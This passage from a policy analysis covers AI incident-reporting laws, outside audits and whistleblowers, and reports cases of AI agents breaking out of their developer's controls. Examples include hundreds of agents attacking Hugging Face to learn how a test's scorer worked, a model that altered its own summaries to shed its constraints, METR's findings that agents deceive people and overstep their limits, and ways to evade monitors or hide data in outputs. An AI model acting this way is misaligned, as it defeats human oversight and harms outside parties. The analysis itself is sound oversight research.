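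California's attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to send a summary, makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk or breaks its own framework. Transformer's conclusion that oversight is strictly voluntary therefore goes slightly too far. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of the revenue at which a developer starts to count as large. Suing a developer for breaking its framework is of little use if the framework is undemanding, and Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the Secure AI Project, told Transformer that nothing in the laws requires companies' safety practices to reach a minimum standard. A company can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

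### Was the Hugging Face attack reportable?

Soon after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, the lawyer Mackenzie Arnold wrote that the incident seemingly would not qualify for reporting under any of the three state laws. Transformer quotes him as adding, "We've made the bar for incident reporting so high, that almost nothing qualifies."

The state laws share a definition of a critical safety incident, which relies on the term "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident in which the model does one of three things: gives expert help with weapons of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control. An event qualifies as a critical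 safety incident if it meets any of the four descriptions below.

| What the laws count | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury | No reported injuries |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | An unsupervised cyberattack, but no reported damage near $1 billion |
| Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control of the agents, but there were no reported injuries |
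| A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The deception clause is the only one that does not require injury or disaster. It would apply only if the agents had deceived OpenAI, and bypassing a control does not always involve deception. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) describes an agent that tried to hide its actions, but not whether it was hiding them from OpenAI or Hugging Face.

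OpenAI probably also could not rely on the exemption for tests. It covers only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and the attack happened during a test of hacking skill, which the agents used to escape OpenAI's controls.

The hardest condition to judge is whether the attack showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Hundreds of agents had broken into an outside company without anyone telling them to, which is some evidence that they could do greater damage elsewhere. OpenAI could reply that one break-in does not show a material risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. The developer judges this first, and if it decides not to report the attack, the regulator may never hear of it.

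Arnold's "seemingly" is therefore about right. A cautious lawyer might have advised OpenAI to report the attack, but the company could have defended a decision not to. Arnold's broader complaint also has support, because none of the other 2026 incidents described here clearly meets the definition. Even if a model copied its own weights to an outside server, the incident would not meet the clause on stolen weights unless somebody was hurt.

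The deadlines would have made little difference in this case. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July and told the public on 21 July. It would have had until 4 August to report under California's rule and until about 23 July under the New York and Illinois rules. The New York and Illinois deadlines could conceivably have fallen earlier, because the 72 hours can begin when a developer learns enough facts to reasonably believe that a reportable incident has happened. OpenAI's staff had seen several warning signs by early July, but different people knew different facts, and a court might have to decide what the company as a whole knew.

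The EU code fits the attack better because it has no billion-dollar threshold. It gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after they learn that their model was involved, so the deadline would have been 25 July. But the AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale, while the internal model that carried out most of the attack was not, so OpenAI might have had to report only GPT-5.6 Sol's part.

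The code is less helpful for the German wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that OpenAI has signed the code, but that a wiki full of agents' posts is not clearly a security breach or a serious harm.

### Operators outside the laws

The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company runs them. Its treatment of powerful models that stay inside a company is less clear. The duties fall on companies that place a model on the EU market, and a recital (an explanatory passage that creates no duties itself) exempts some purely internal uses. But the same recital adds that models posing systemic risk, broadly the most powerful ones, should always be subject to the relevant obligations, so lawyers could cite it both for and against applying the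 duties to these internal models.

The American laws exclude governments less directly. New York and Illinois define the "person" who can be a developer as an individual, a business or another nongovernmental group, so an armed force that trained its own model would not count as a developer. New York, Illinois and California all leave risks from the federal government's lawful activity out of their definitions of catastrophic risk. California's law, SB 53, also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a federal contract.

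The Defense Department is a third party, so on a literal reading of the law, a developer that gave it a new or substantially modified frontier model would have to publish a transparency report. The developer could redact passages to protect national security, or argue that its contract overrides the requirement. The report would cover the model's intended uses and risks, but not what the military later did with it.

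Computing thresholds exclude most private operators. If an H100 chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 100,000 of them need 29 days to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations. Satellites and chip records are also most likely to reveal developers that train on this scale. An organisation that only runs a downloaded model is not a frontier developer, whatever it does with the model. Its position is less clear if it retrains the model, because the laws count the computing used for later changes together with that used for the original training.

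Better training methods will also bring capable models below the laws' computing threshold. If the computing needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 2 × 10^26 operations to train now would take about 7 × 10^25 next year and no longer be covered. Anticipating this problem, California requires its Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definitions.

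A company like Safe Superintelligence, which has no product, could pass the computing threshold and still have less than $500 million in revenue. It would have to report critical safety incidents but would not have to send regular summaries of internal risk. In all three states, only large developers face civil penalties for failing to report an incident, so a small frontier developer is legally required to report but faces no civil penalty if it doesn't. Lawmakers wrote in SB 53 that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and that these companies' models may one day need further legislation.

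### OpenAI's voluntary framework

OpenAI set itself a much lower threshold for reporting in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which it published on 16 September 2026 after the criticism over the German wiki. That framework is separate from the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI (2026) published in May to explain how it complies with SB 53 and the EU code.

Any OpenAI employee can flag a possible case of misalignment, and senior safety and alignment leaders then decide whether to investigate, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks for publication. OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, including those that affect outsiders,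 have no fixed timetable. OpenAI said the Hugging Face attack would have been a complex case, The Korea Times reports, so the company would have had no deadline for telling the public about it.

The six reports that accompanied the framework describe behaviour the state laws would almost never cover. In one case, a model ran code to find an answer to a question about lake sizes. The user wanted a source, so the model uploaded a file to the internet and cited it without telling the user. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* also describes an unreleased model that altered the summaries it used to continue its own work, so that it would disregard its normal constraints. OpenAI found 27 instances of this.

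OpenAI acknowledged that its earlier disclosures had been ad hoc and that it had often waited until it could combine several cases. One of the six incidents occurred in October 2025, about 11 months before the public heard of it. According to Transformer, the company had also taken at least ten weeks to disclose the incident in which a model posted to GitHub.

The framework lets OpenAI decide which cases to investigate and publish. According to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*, the company said it had not disclosed the wiki episode because the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. NDTV adds that OpenAI had acknowledged some incidents, including an intrusion into the software library RubyGems, only after others had reported them publicly. OpenAI said its six reports did not cover every known case or show how often misalignment occurs.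 The framework does not bind any other developer, though OpenAI hopes it will lead to an industry standard.

### The case for wider duties

A law that requires a report only after death or a billion dollars in damage gives regulators little chance to learn from smaller failures. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine examples of incident reporting in safety-critical industries. It treats the reporting of near misses, and the balance between compulsory reporting above a threshold and voluntary reporting, as important design choices for AI incident reporting. The Hugging Face attack was far more serious for its victim than a near miss, but it may have been too small to require a report under the state laws.

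A very low threshold could produce more reports than regulators can read. OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly reviewing tens of thousands of incidents in September. If a new law required them to report 20,000, and each report took an hour to read, a single official working 2,000 hours a year would need ten years to read them all. The most serious cases could easily get lost, and companies might write vague reports to save time. Larger regulatory offices would help, and New York and Illinois already plan to charge large developers for the cost of running theirs.

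Lawmakers could instead require a report whenever a model gains unauthorised access to an outside party's computers, whatever the damage. This rule would have covered the attack on Hugging Face, the Claude intrusions and the Gemini hacks, without including every test in which a model briefly evaded a monitor. It would still miss sabotage inside the company, and it might miss the German wiki incident because anyone could edit the wiki. Developers could report the cases this rule leaves out as regular totals, with details of the worst ones.

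Reports can also create a security risk. An account of how a model escaped may help somebody repeat the attack, and a government office that collects such accounts becomes a target for spies. These risks are a good reason to keep technical details confidential until the victim has repaired the weakness, but a much weaker reason to withhold the developer's name and a short description of the harm indefinitely. OpenAI and Anthropic both published accounts of their intrusions within weeks of identifying them, so disclosure can be compatible with security.

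The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, sees a role for informal exchanges as well as formal incident reports. For instance, a developer might brief a government agency about a new ability or early test results. Companies may speak more freely this way than in a document that could lead to a penalty. But informal exchange works best with companies that already want to cooperate, and it gives the public even less information than SB 53 does.

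On 9 September, Lehane (2026) announced in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI would push for mandatory national safety requirements. The Indian Express reports that the company is also developing proposals for reporting incidents to the federal government. New York can strengthen its own rules without a new law, because the RAISE Act lets its regulator consider additional reporting and publication requirements.

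### Events that nobody is able to report

Even a broad reporting duty would cover only events that the operator has detected and traced to its own system. In the invented example of an internal system, the operator detected 30 per cent of harmful events and traced 90 per cent of those to the system. If a law made the operator report every event it had traced, the regulator would hear of 27 in 100 harmful events, and the other 73 could legally go unreported. If the regulator kept the reports confidential, as the American laws require, the public would learn little more than before.

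A strict reporting duty could discourage a company from searching its logs, because SB 53's 15-day reporting period begins only when the developer discovers an incident. The state laws require large developers to describe how they identify critical safety incidents, but set no minimum standard for monitoring.

Outsiders can fill part of the gap. California must give members of the public a way to report critical safety incidents, and the other two states will have to do the same. A victim like Hugging Face could file a report before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. The state may review the report but does not have to, and if it did, officials would still need to find the operator.

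The regulator also has to know that an operator exists. New York and Illinois will require large frontier developers to file a statement naming themselves and their main owners, and will publish a list of those that have filed. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid fees. A company that has kept its existence secret could choose not to file, and the state would have to find the company before it could collect the penalty and fees.

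## What can auditors establish behind closed doors?

A reporting law depends on what the operator has noticed and how honestly the operator describes it. An auditor, an outside party with access the public lacks, can sometimes find what the operator missed. How much the auditor can establish depends mainly on what the operator lets them see.

| What the auditor gets | Can it reveal a hidden system? | Can it reveal hidden capabilities? | Can it reveal hidden conduct? |
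|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Only if the company lists the system | The company's own test results | Incidents the company has recorded |
| The model | No | Yes, through the auditor's own tests | Only how the model behaves in tests |
| Logs | Yes, if the system's activity is in them | Partly, from the work the system has done | Past actions, if the logs are complete |
| Conversations with staff | Yes, if somebody mentions it | Staff's experience of using the system | Problems that nobody wrote down |
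| A place inside the company | Yes, if the auditor comes across it | Tests, records and staff's experience | The same, and how staff respond to warnings |

Until recently, outside evaluators often got only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. OpenAI did not intend to release the model that carried out most of the attack. Tests of a model also reveal little about the company's monitoring or how its staff would react to a warning.

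Giving auditors deeper access can change what the public knows about hidden capabilities. In autumn 2026, METR reported on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* summarises METR's finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Including more of Anthropic's internal models had raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. But Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk, so readers could not check part of the argument.

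### METR's assessment of four companies

In February and March 2026, METR assessed the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It wanted to know whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. Such a deployment would be secret even from the company that owned the computers. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the companies also shared non-public information, including how they used the models internally.

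METR looked at what the agents could do, whether they would attempt something harmful, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. Agents could finish software projects that take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check, but they were much weaker at strategy and stealth. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme steps to gain lasting power. The companies' monitors caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. A METR researcher working inside Anthropic found weaknesses in its monitoring, though METR thought current models would find them very hard to exploit.

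METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

The conclusion is less reassuring if nobody is investigating. In the Hugging Face attack a few months later, OpenAI's agents coordinated for days without permission while the company failed to connect the warnings it had already received. The attack was not quite a rogue deployment, because OpenAI had launched the agents itself.

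METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Of these, 18 came from METR's own tests, 24 from public documents, and two from companies in the assessment, which shared them anonymously. Of the public cases, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes about its models. Even an auditor with unusual access therefore learned of most real-world incidents from what one developer had already published. The companies may have had few other serious cases to share, or they may have held some back.

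None of the 44 incidents involved an agent effectively disabling a monitor or erasing the evidence, so METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught them all. But an incident in which an agent erased the evidence would be less likely to appear on the list. METR acknowledges that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that the companies missed or did not report.

METR's assessment missed at least one serious incident. Anthropic did not discover the January intrusion by a Claude model until August, so it could not have told METR about it in February or March. Anthropic found the intrusion while gathering logs for METR, which suggests that preparing for an audit can reveal things the company did not know.

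### What METR added on the Hugging Face attack

After the attack, OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to examine its records. Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 agent transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' improvised message board. The investigators also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers.

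The records changed the public account of how large the attack was and why it happened. The investigation found about 700 attacking agents, where people had assumed one or two, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). News reports had commonly described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). METR found that, within hours of starting the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, because they thought it would check how they had obtained their answers. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not switched on any such check.

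The agents' motive matters for preventing another attack. If a company thinks its agents want the answers, it may hide the answers better, but doing so would not have removed these agents' reason for attacking Hugging Face. METR also found that many agents had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible, which drove them to look for ways to cheat. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs cannot be broken into by the intended route.

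OpenAI's report covers a longer period, but Forlini criticised it for omitting the instructions the agents had received. METR's report partly fills this gap. The instructions told the agents to use only one specified weakness in the target and warned that any other approach would fail, but the agents looked for ways around this limit.

OpenAI set the dates the investigation would cover. OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, six close to ones METR had already published and one added at OpenAI's request. The agreed scope excluded the message boards agents had used since May, the later attack on OpenAI's own network, and the quality of the company's response. METR could not run the internal model or search OpenAI's systems directly. It could explain in detail the attack it investigated, but could not establish whether that attack was part of a wider pattern.

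The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. METR caught some of the agents' errors and expects it missed others. METR found no sign that the model had lied in its analysis, but was not confident it would have noticed. Using a rival developer's model might have reduced this risk, but would probably have meant sending OpenAI's confidential records to a competitor.

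### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, and Anthropic committed to hosting them. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same and said evaluators would have "employee-like access".

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving a METR team this kind of access. OpenAI followed on 16 November with four narrower pilots, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research will examine whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards, and plans to test the company's monitoring separately. Goodfire, which studies the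 internal workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce's staff will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

The terms for METR at Anthropic and Apollo at OpenAI differ considerably:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
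|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Scope | Models, safety practices and risk management | Agreed claims, models and periods |
| Access to staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information | Employees whom OpenAI has approved, though Apollo can suggest others |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot block it | Apollo can publish its conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the supporting evidence |
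| Redactions | Narrow categories, including customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable |

The details of Anthropic's arrangement with METR come from UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. METR's team has company laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Other evaluators at Anthropic get less access. SecureBio, a biosafety nonprofit, does narrow reviews and needs the company's permission to publish them.

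Several researchers think OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who helped uncover the agents on the German wiki, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. It added that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

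Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but agrees that the terms fall short of the pledge. The criticism is strongest when an auditor is looking for unknown problems. An auditor can use approved employees and selected records to answer the questions that Apollo and OpenAI have agreed on, but internal messages might reveal a problem that nobody had thought to ask about. In June, for instance, OpenAI's responders knew that agents were using a message board, while some of the company's leaders did not.

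Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly describe the conditions and limits of Apollo's work. This is a useful safeguard because if OpenAI withholds evidence or declines to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can tell readers how this affects its conclusions.

### Following a plan and being safe

All these arrangements are voluntary, but from 2028 Illinois's AI safety law, SB 315, will require large developers to have an outside auditor check each year whether they follow their own published safety plans.

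A company can fully comply with a weak plan, such as one that promises to monitor 20 per cent of an AI system's activity, chosen at random. An auditor who finds that the company monitored 20 per cent can report full compliance, although a single harmful action would still have a four in five chance of going unmonitored. An auditor checking for safety would have to ask whether 20 per cent was enough. A company might also break its plan without endangering anybody, for example by finishing some paperwork late.

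Compliance is easier to audit than safety because auditors can check a company against its own plan. Two competent auditors should usually agree on whether the company monitored what it promised to monitor, and a court can understand their evidence. They might disagree on whether a model is safe to use inside the company, because nobody has agreed how much risk is acceptable. METR's conclusion that agents "plausibly" could have started a rogue deployment is informative but would be hard to turn into a pass or a fail.

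Compliance audits also give companies a reason to weaken their plans, because an undemanding plan is easier to follow, and the state laws leave them free to do so. These audits will therefore work best if regulators or the public also press companies to keep their plans demanding.

Courts can sometimes force a company to produce evidence that a voluntary auditor could only request. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November and described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI can contest that allegation. The company has described a handful of incidents but was reportedly reviewing tens of thousands, and the case may reveal more about the others if it goes ahead.

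### How does an auditor know that every system was shown?

An auditor can examine everything a company provides and still miss a system that nobody mentioned. Baker and colleagues therefore separate checking what an operator declares from checking that it has declared everything. Finding undeclared data centres requires the physical searches described earlier. At a known data centre, an auditor can compare the recorded work with the computing power available.

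Suppose a company has 100,000 chips running for 30 days, or 72 million chip-hours. If its declared work adds up to 66 million, it has to account for the other 6 million, which is equivalent to about 8,300 chips running all month. Some chips may have been idle or broken, or they may have run a system unknown to the auditor. Baker and colleagues suggest using power meters and other sensors to help estimate the total, so that the auditor need not rely on the company's figure. The method suits large projects, because a hidden system on 100 chips would account for only 0.1 per cent of the total, which could easily fall within the margin of error.

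Auditors can also check one set of records against another. For its first two visits to OpenAI, METR had about 285 transcripts, which the company had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR pointed out that the selection might be incomplete. OpenAI invited METR back and provided 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, including some that METR already had. METR then picked 100 random messages from the agents' message board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. It concluded that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board.

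This test allowed METR to detect transcripts missing from its collection, because the message board was a separate record of the same events, but not activity missing from both. METR knew that agents had also communicated elsewhere, though it judged this to be a small share of the total. OpenAI had supplied both sets of records, so the test was stronger evidence against an accidental gap than against deliberate concealment.

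### The Oxford proposal

A more ambitious idea is to create a record of everything that enters or leaves a data centre, in a form the operator cannot later change. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, set out a design for this, which Oxford's AI Governance Initiative published in April. It would work as follows:

1. Every cable that carries data into or out of the data centre passes through a gateway.
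2. The gateway removes places where the operator could hide a message. It overwrites unused or freely chosen parts of each packet's address information and sends packets on a fixed schedule, so their timing cannot carry a code.
3. The gateway calculates a hash of the contents. A hash is a short digital fingerprint that changes if the data change, but cannot feasibly be turned back into the data.
4. The auditor receives only the hashes, while the operator keeps the data.
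5. Later, the auditor chooses some hashes and asks for the data behind them. The operator sends the data to a secure facility, which confirms that they match and reruns the declared model to see whether it gives the same answers.

The operator can keep its secrets from the auditor but cannot rewrite its records unnoticed. Neither side has to trust the other's equipment, because optical splitters give both a copy of the relevant signals. By checking enough of the traffic, the auditor can establish that the operator had little spare computing power for undeclared work.

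Random checks can be efficient. If the operator could not account for one hash in 1,000, an auditor who checked 3,000 at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one of the unexplained hashes (1 − 0.999^3000).

The design depends on some demanding assumptions. Inspectors must ensure that no data leave by another route, such as a hidden radio transmitter. The secure facility must be able to repeat the model's calculations accurately, which is difficult because the same model can give slightly different answers on different hardware. An operator could use those small differences to hide information in ordinary answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits could escape with each token, the word or word fragment that a model produces:

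200,000 chips × 2,000 tokens per second × 0.1 bits = 40 million bits per second

At that rate, an operator could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case in which the whole site is busy and the operator controls all the answers. Making models' answers exactly repeatable would prevent much of this leakage, and some developers have made progress on this.

The gateway also records only traffic that crosses the data centre's boundary. If a model sabotaged files inside and sent nothing out, the hashes would not reveal it. The gateway would have recorded traffic from an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but the auditor would have seen only hashes. It would have been most useful after Hugging Face raised the alarm, when investigators could have demanded the matching data and used the hashes to confirm that neither OpenAI nor its agents had altered it.

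The design is not ready for use. Cankaya and colleagues' software simulation handled about 39 million bits a second, while a typical data centre connection carries 100 billion. Specialised equipment already processes traffic at that speed, and Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration in a few months. They estimate that a site with 100,000 chips would need about €22.5 million of hard drives to store a year of outgoing data, less than 1 per cent of the data centre's cost. Security experts would still have to try to defeat the complete system.

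### Independence, confidentiality and security

An auditor who needs the company's permission to return has a reason not to upset it. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of its models. It acknowledged that its work depends on good relations with companies, and that fear of discouraging future investigations had influenced some decisions about wording and redactions. METR stands by its conclusions, and its openness lets readers take this pressure into account. Auditors with a legal right of access would face less pressure.

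Other assessors may have closer commercial ties. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. Such work may still make OpenAI's models safer, but Goodfire's findings would be weaker evidence for an outsider who doubted OpenAI.

Confidentiality can leave the public with little information even when an audit goes well. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. They found several weaknesses and gave the company a 61-page report, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The public got a broad summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected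 its production safeguards, but the researchers had not verified this. Publishing details of an unrepaired weakness would have been reckless. After the company repairs a weakness, though, an auditor could confirm the fix without explaining how to exploit the original fault.

Auditors can also become a security risk. METR (2026) disclosed two attempts by outsiders to get into its systems. In one, in March, attackers stole a key for using public AI models. METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information, but an auditor holding several companies' secrets would be an attractive target. AI companies also worry that evaluators might take their secrets to competitors.

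Keeping the evidence on the company's premises reduces both risks. In the July pilot at OpenAI, the researchers used company devices that never left the building, and somebody accompanied them on site. But the company can then see what its auditors are looking at, which may make it harder to investigate something it wants to hide.

### Cleared auditors and military systems

An armed force could give auditors with security clearances the same kinds of access. Congress's auditors and the Pentagon's inspector general already examine strategy, staffing and purchasing. To look for misconduct, they would also need logs of what the systems had done.

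To find errors like the false report about the Chinese ship, cleared auditors could take a random sample of intelligence reports and search the chatbot's logs for matching text, much as METR matched messages to transcripts. They could then check the AI's claims against the original intelligence. This could uncover errors that had not yet led to an operation, if the analysts had used a system that kept logs.

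The auditors could publish the number and severity of the incidents they found without naming targets or sources. They could also tell the public whether redactions had removed anything important to their conclusions, as METR did after the Hugging Face attack. A simpler version of the Oxford idea might help too. An agency could give hashes of its logs to an inspector general, who could later tell whether anyone had altered the logs.

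Even with clearance, these auditors would depend on the government for permission to see the evidence and publish their findings, and they might face prosecution if they published without it. They would also struggle to know whether they had seen every system. An auditor cleared for the AI uses that the Pentagon has reported might not be cleared for a more secret programme, or even know that it existed.

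## When do insiders reveal what outsiders cannot see?

An auditor who examines every system on an operator's list may not know that one is missing, but someone who works on the missing system does. Staff can also know about an event that left no trace outside the building, so they matter most when the public has the least evidence. Users exposed the faults in GPT-4o and Grok, and Hugging Face announced the attack on its own servers. But if a model sabotages its developer's research, or an intelligence agency's software wrongly marks people for surveillance, there may be no users to complain, and any victims may not know they were harmed.

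An insider who speaks can both disclose misconduct and attribute it, since they usually know whose system was involved. Insiders are less help with detection, because if a model hides its actions well enough to fool its operator, the staff don't know about them either and have nothing to leak. Staff may also know only part of what happened. For example, what an OpenAI employee could have revealed about the agents' message board in early July depended on which employee spoke.

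### Telling the company, the authorities or the press

An employee who finds a problem can report it internally, take it to a public authority or tell a journalist. An internal report may be the fastest way to stop the harm, because managers can switch a system off the same day, but the public learns nothing unless the company discloses it. An authority can investigate and sometimes punish, though it may keep the report confidential. A leak to the press reaches the public directly, but the person who leaks usually has the least legal protection.

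Insiders often try several routes in turn. From 1932 the US Public Health Service studied hundreds of Black men with syphilis in Tuskegee, Alabama, without treating them. Peter Buxtun, who worked for the service, objected internally in 1966 and again in 1968, but officials continued the study. He then took the story to a journalist. The Associated Press published it in July 1972, and the study ended that year.

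An authority that receives a report can also choose to make it public. In September 2025 a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on child safety research at Meta, using information from six whistleblowers. Two testified openly and four stayed anonymous. EIN Presswire's *Grassley Probes Meta on Disclosures Alleging Company Disregarded Child Safety Risks* (2026) reproduces a letter in which Senator Chuck Grassley asks Meta about an allegation that it dismissed two of the anonymous whistleblowers after they cooperated. The allegation is unproven and the case did not concern misbehaving AI, but it shows why employees might fear dismissal even when they report lawfully.

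### Warnings from OpenAI's staff

Under OpenAI's exit terms in 2024, departing employees could lose their shares if they criticised the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, risking nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

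That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because they cover reports of illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried them were not illegal. They asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism about risk, to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and not to punish staff who went public after other routes had failed. They accepted that companies should be able to protect trade secrets.

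Two years later, some OpenAI staff raised concerns internally, but it did little good. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, *New York Times*, 29 September 2026) describes emails that two employees sent to top executives months before the Hugging Face attack, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to the fuller text in DT Next, executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no new security measures. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company took such concerns seriously and had internal channels for them.

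The employees' warning is well established because the reporters saw the messages. It is less clear that the better monitoring they wanted would have stopped the attack. OpenAI's existing tools raised alarms in June and July, but staff failed to connect them. The employees also chose what to show the newspaper, which is suing OpenAI over copyright. The executives answered the emails, so it is slightly too strong to say that the emails themselves were "ignored".

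AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people who said some staff had raised security concerns even before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Patrick Wardle, an outside software analyst, told the *Times* that his team's report of a serious flaw languished in OpenAI's official programme until he contacted friends at the company. OpenAI says it acted immediately on flaws that outside researchers raised.

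The public learned of the two employees' emails only after the attack made OpenAI's monitoring a major news story. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's network that July, the employees would have had the same evidence of poor monitoring, but fewer reporters would probably have asked for it.

### Legal protection in December 2026

California and the European Union have laws that protect some people who report problems with AI. A proposed US law, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would add nationwide protection.

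| | California's SB 53 | EU whistleblower directive, applied to the AI Act | Proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | In force, and applied to the AI Act since August 2026 | Not yet law |
| Who can report | Employees of frontier developers, with wider rights for those who handle the most serious risks | Current and former workers, contractors, shareholders, volunteers and job applicants | Current and former employees and contractors of AI companies |
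| What they can report | Breaches of SB 53 and, for some staff, catastrophic risks that break no law | Breaches of the AI Act | Security weaknesses, breaches of federal law on AI, and failures to deal with a substantial and specific danger |
| Whom they can tell | The company, the state attorney general or a federal authority | The company, a national authority or the AI Office, and in some cases the public | The company, federal authorities or Congress |
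| Main gaps | Contractors, outside evaluators and public disclosure | Lawful dangers and classified information | Public disclosure |

*California SB 53* (2025) gives its widest whistleblower rights to a "covered employee", who is responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Such an employee can report a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk even if the company has broken no law. A frontier developer must not punish the employee for reporting or use a contract to prevent it. If the employee sues and shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

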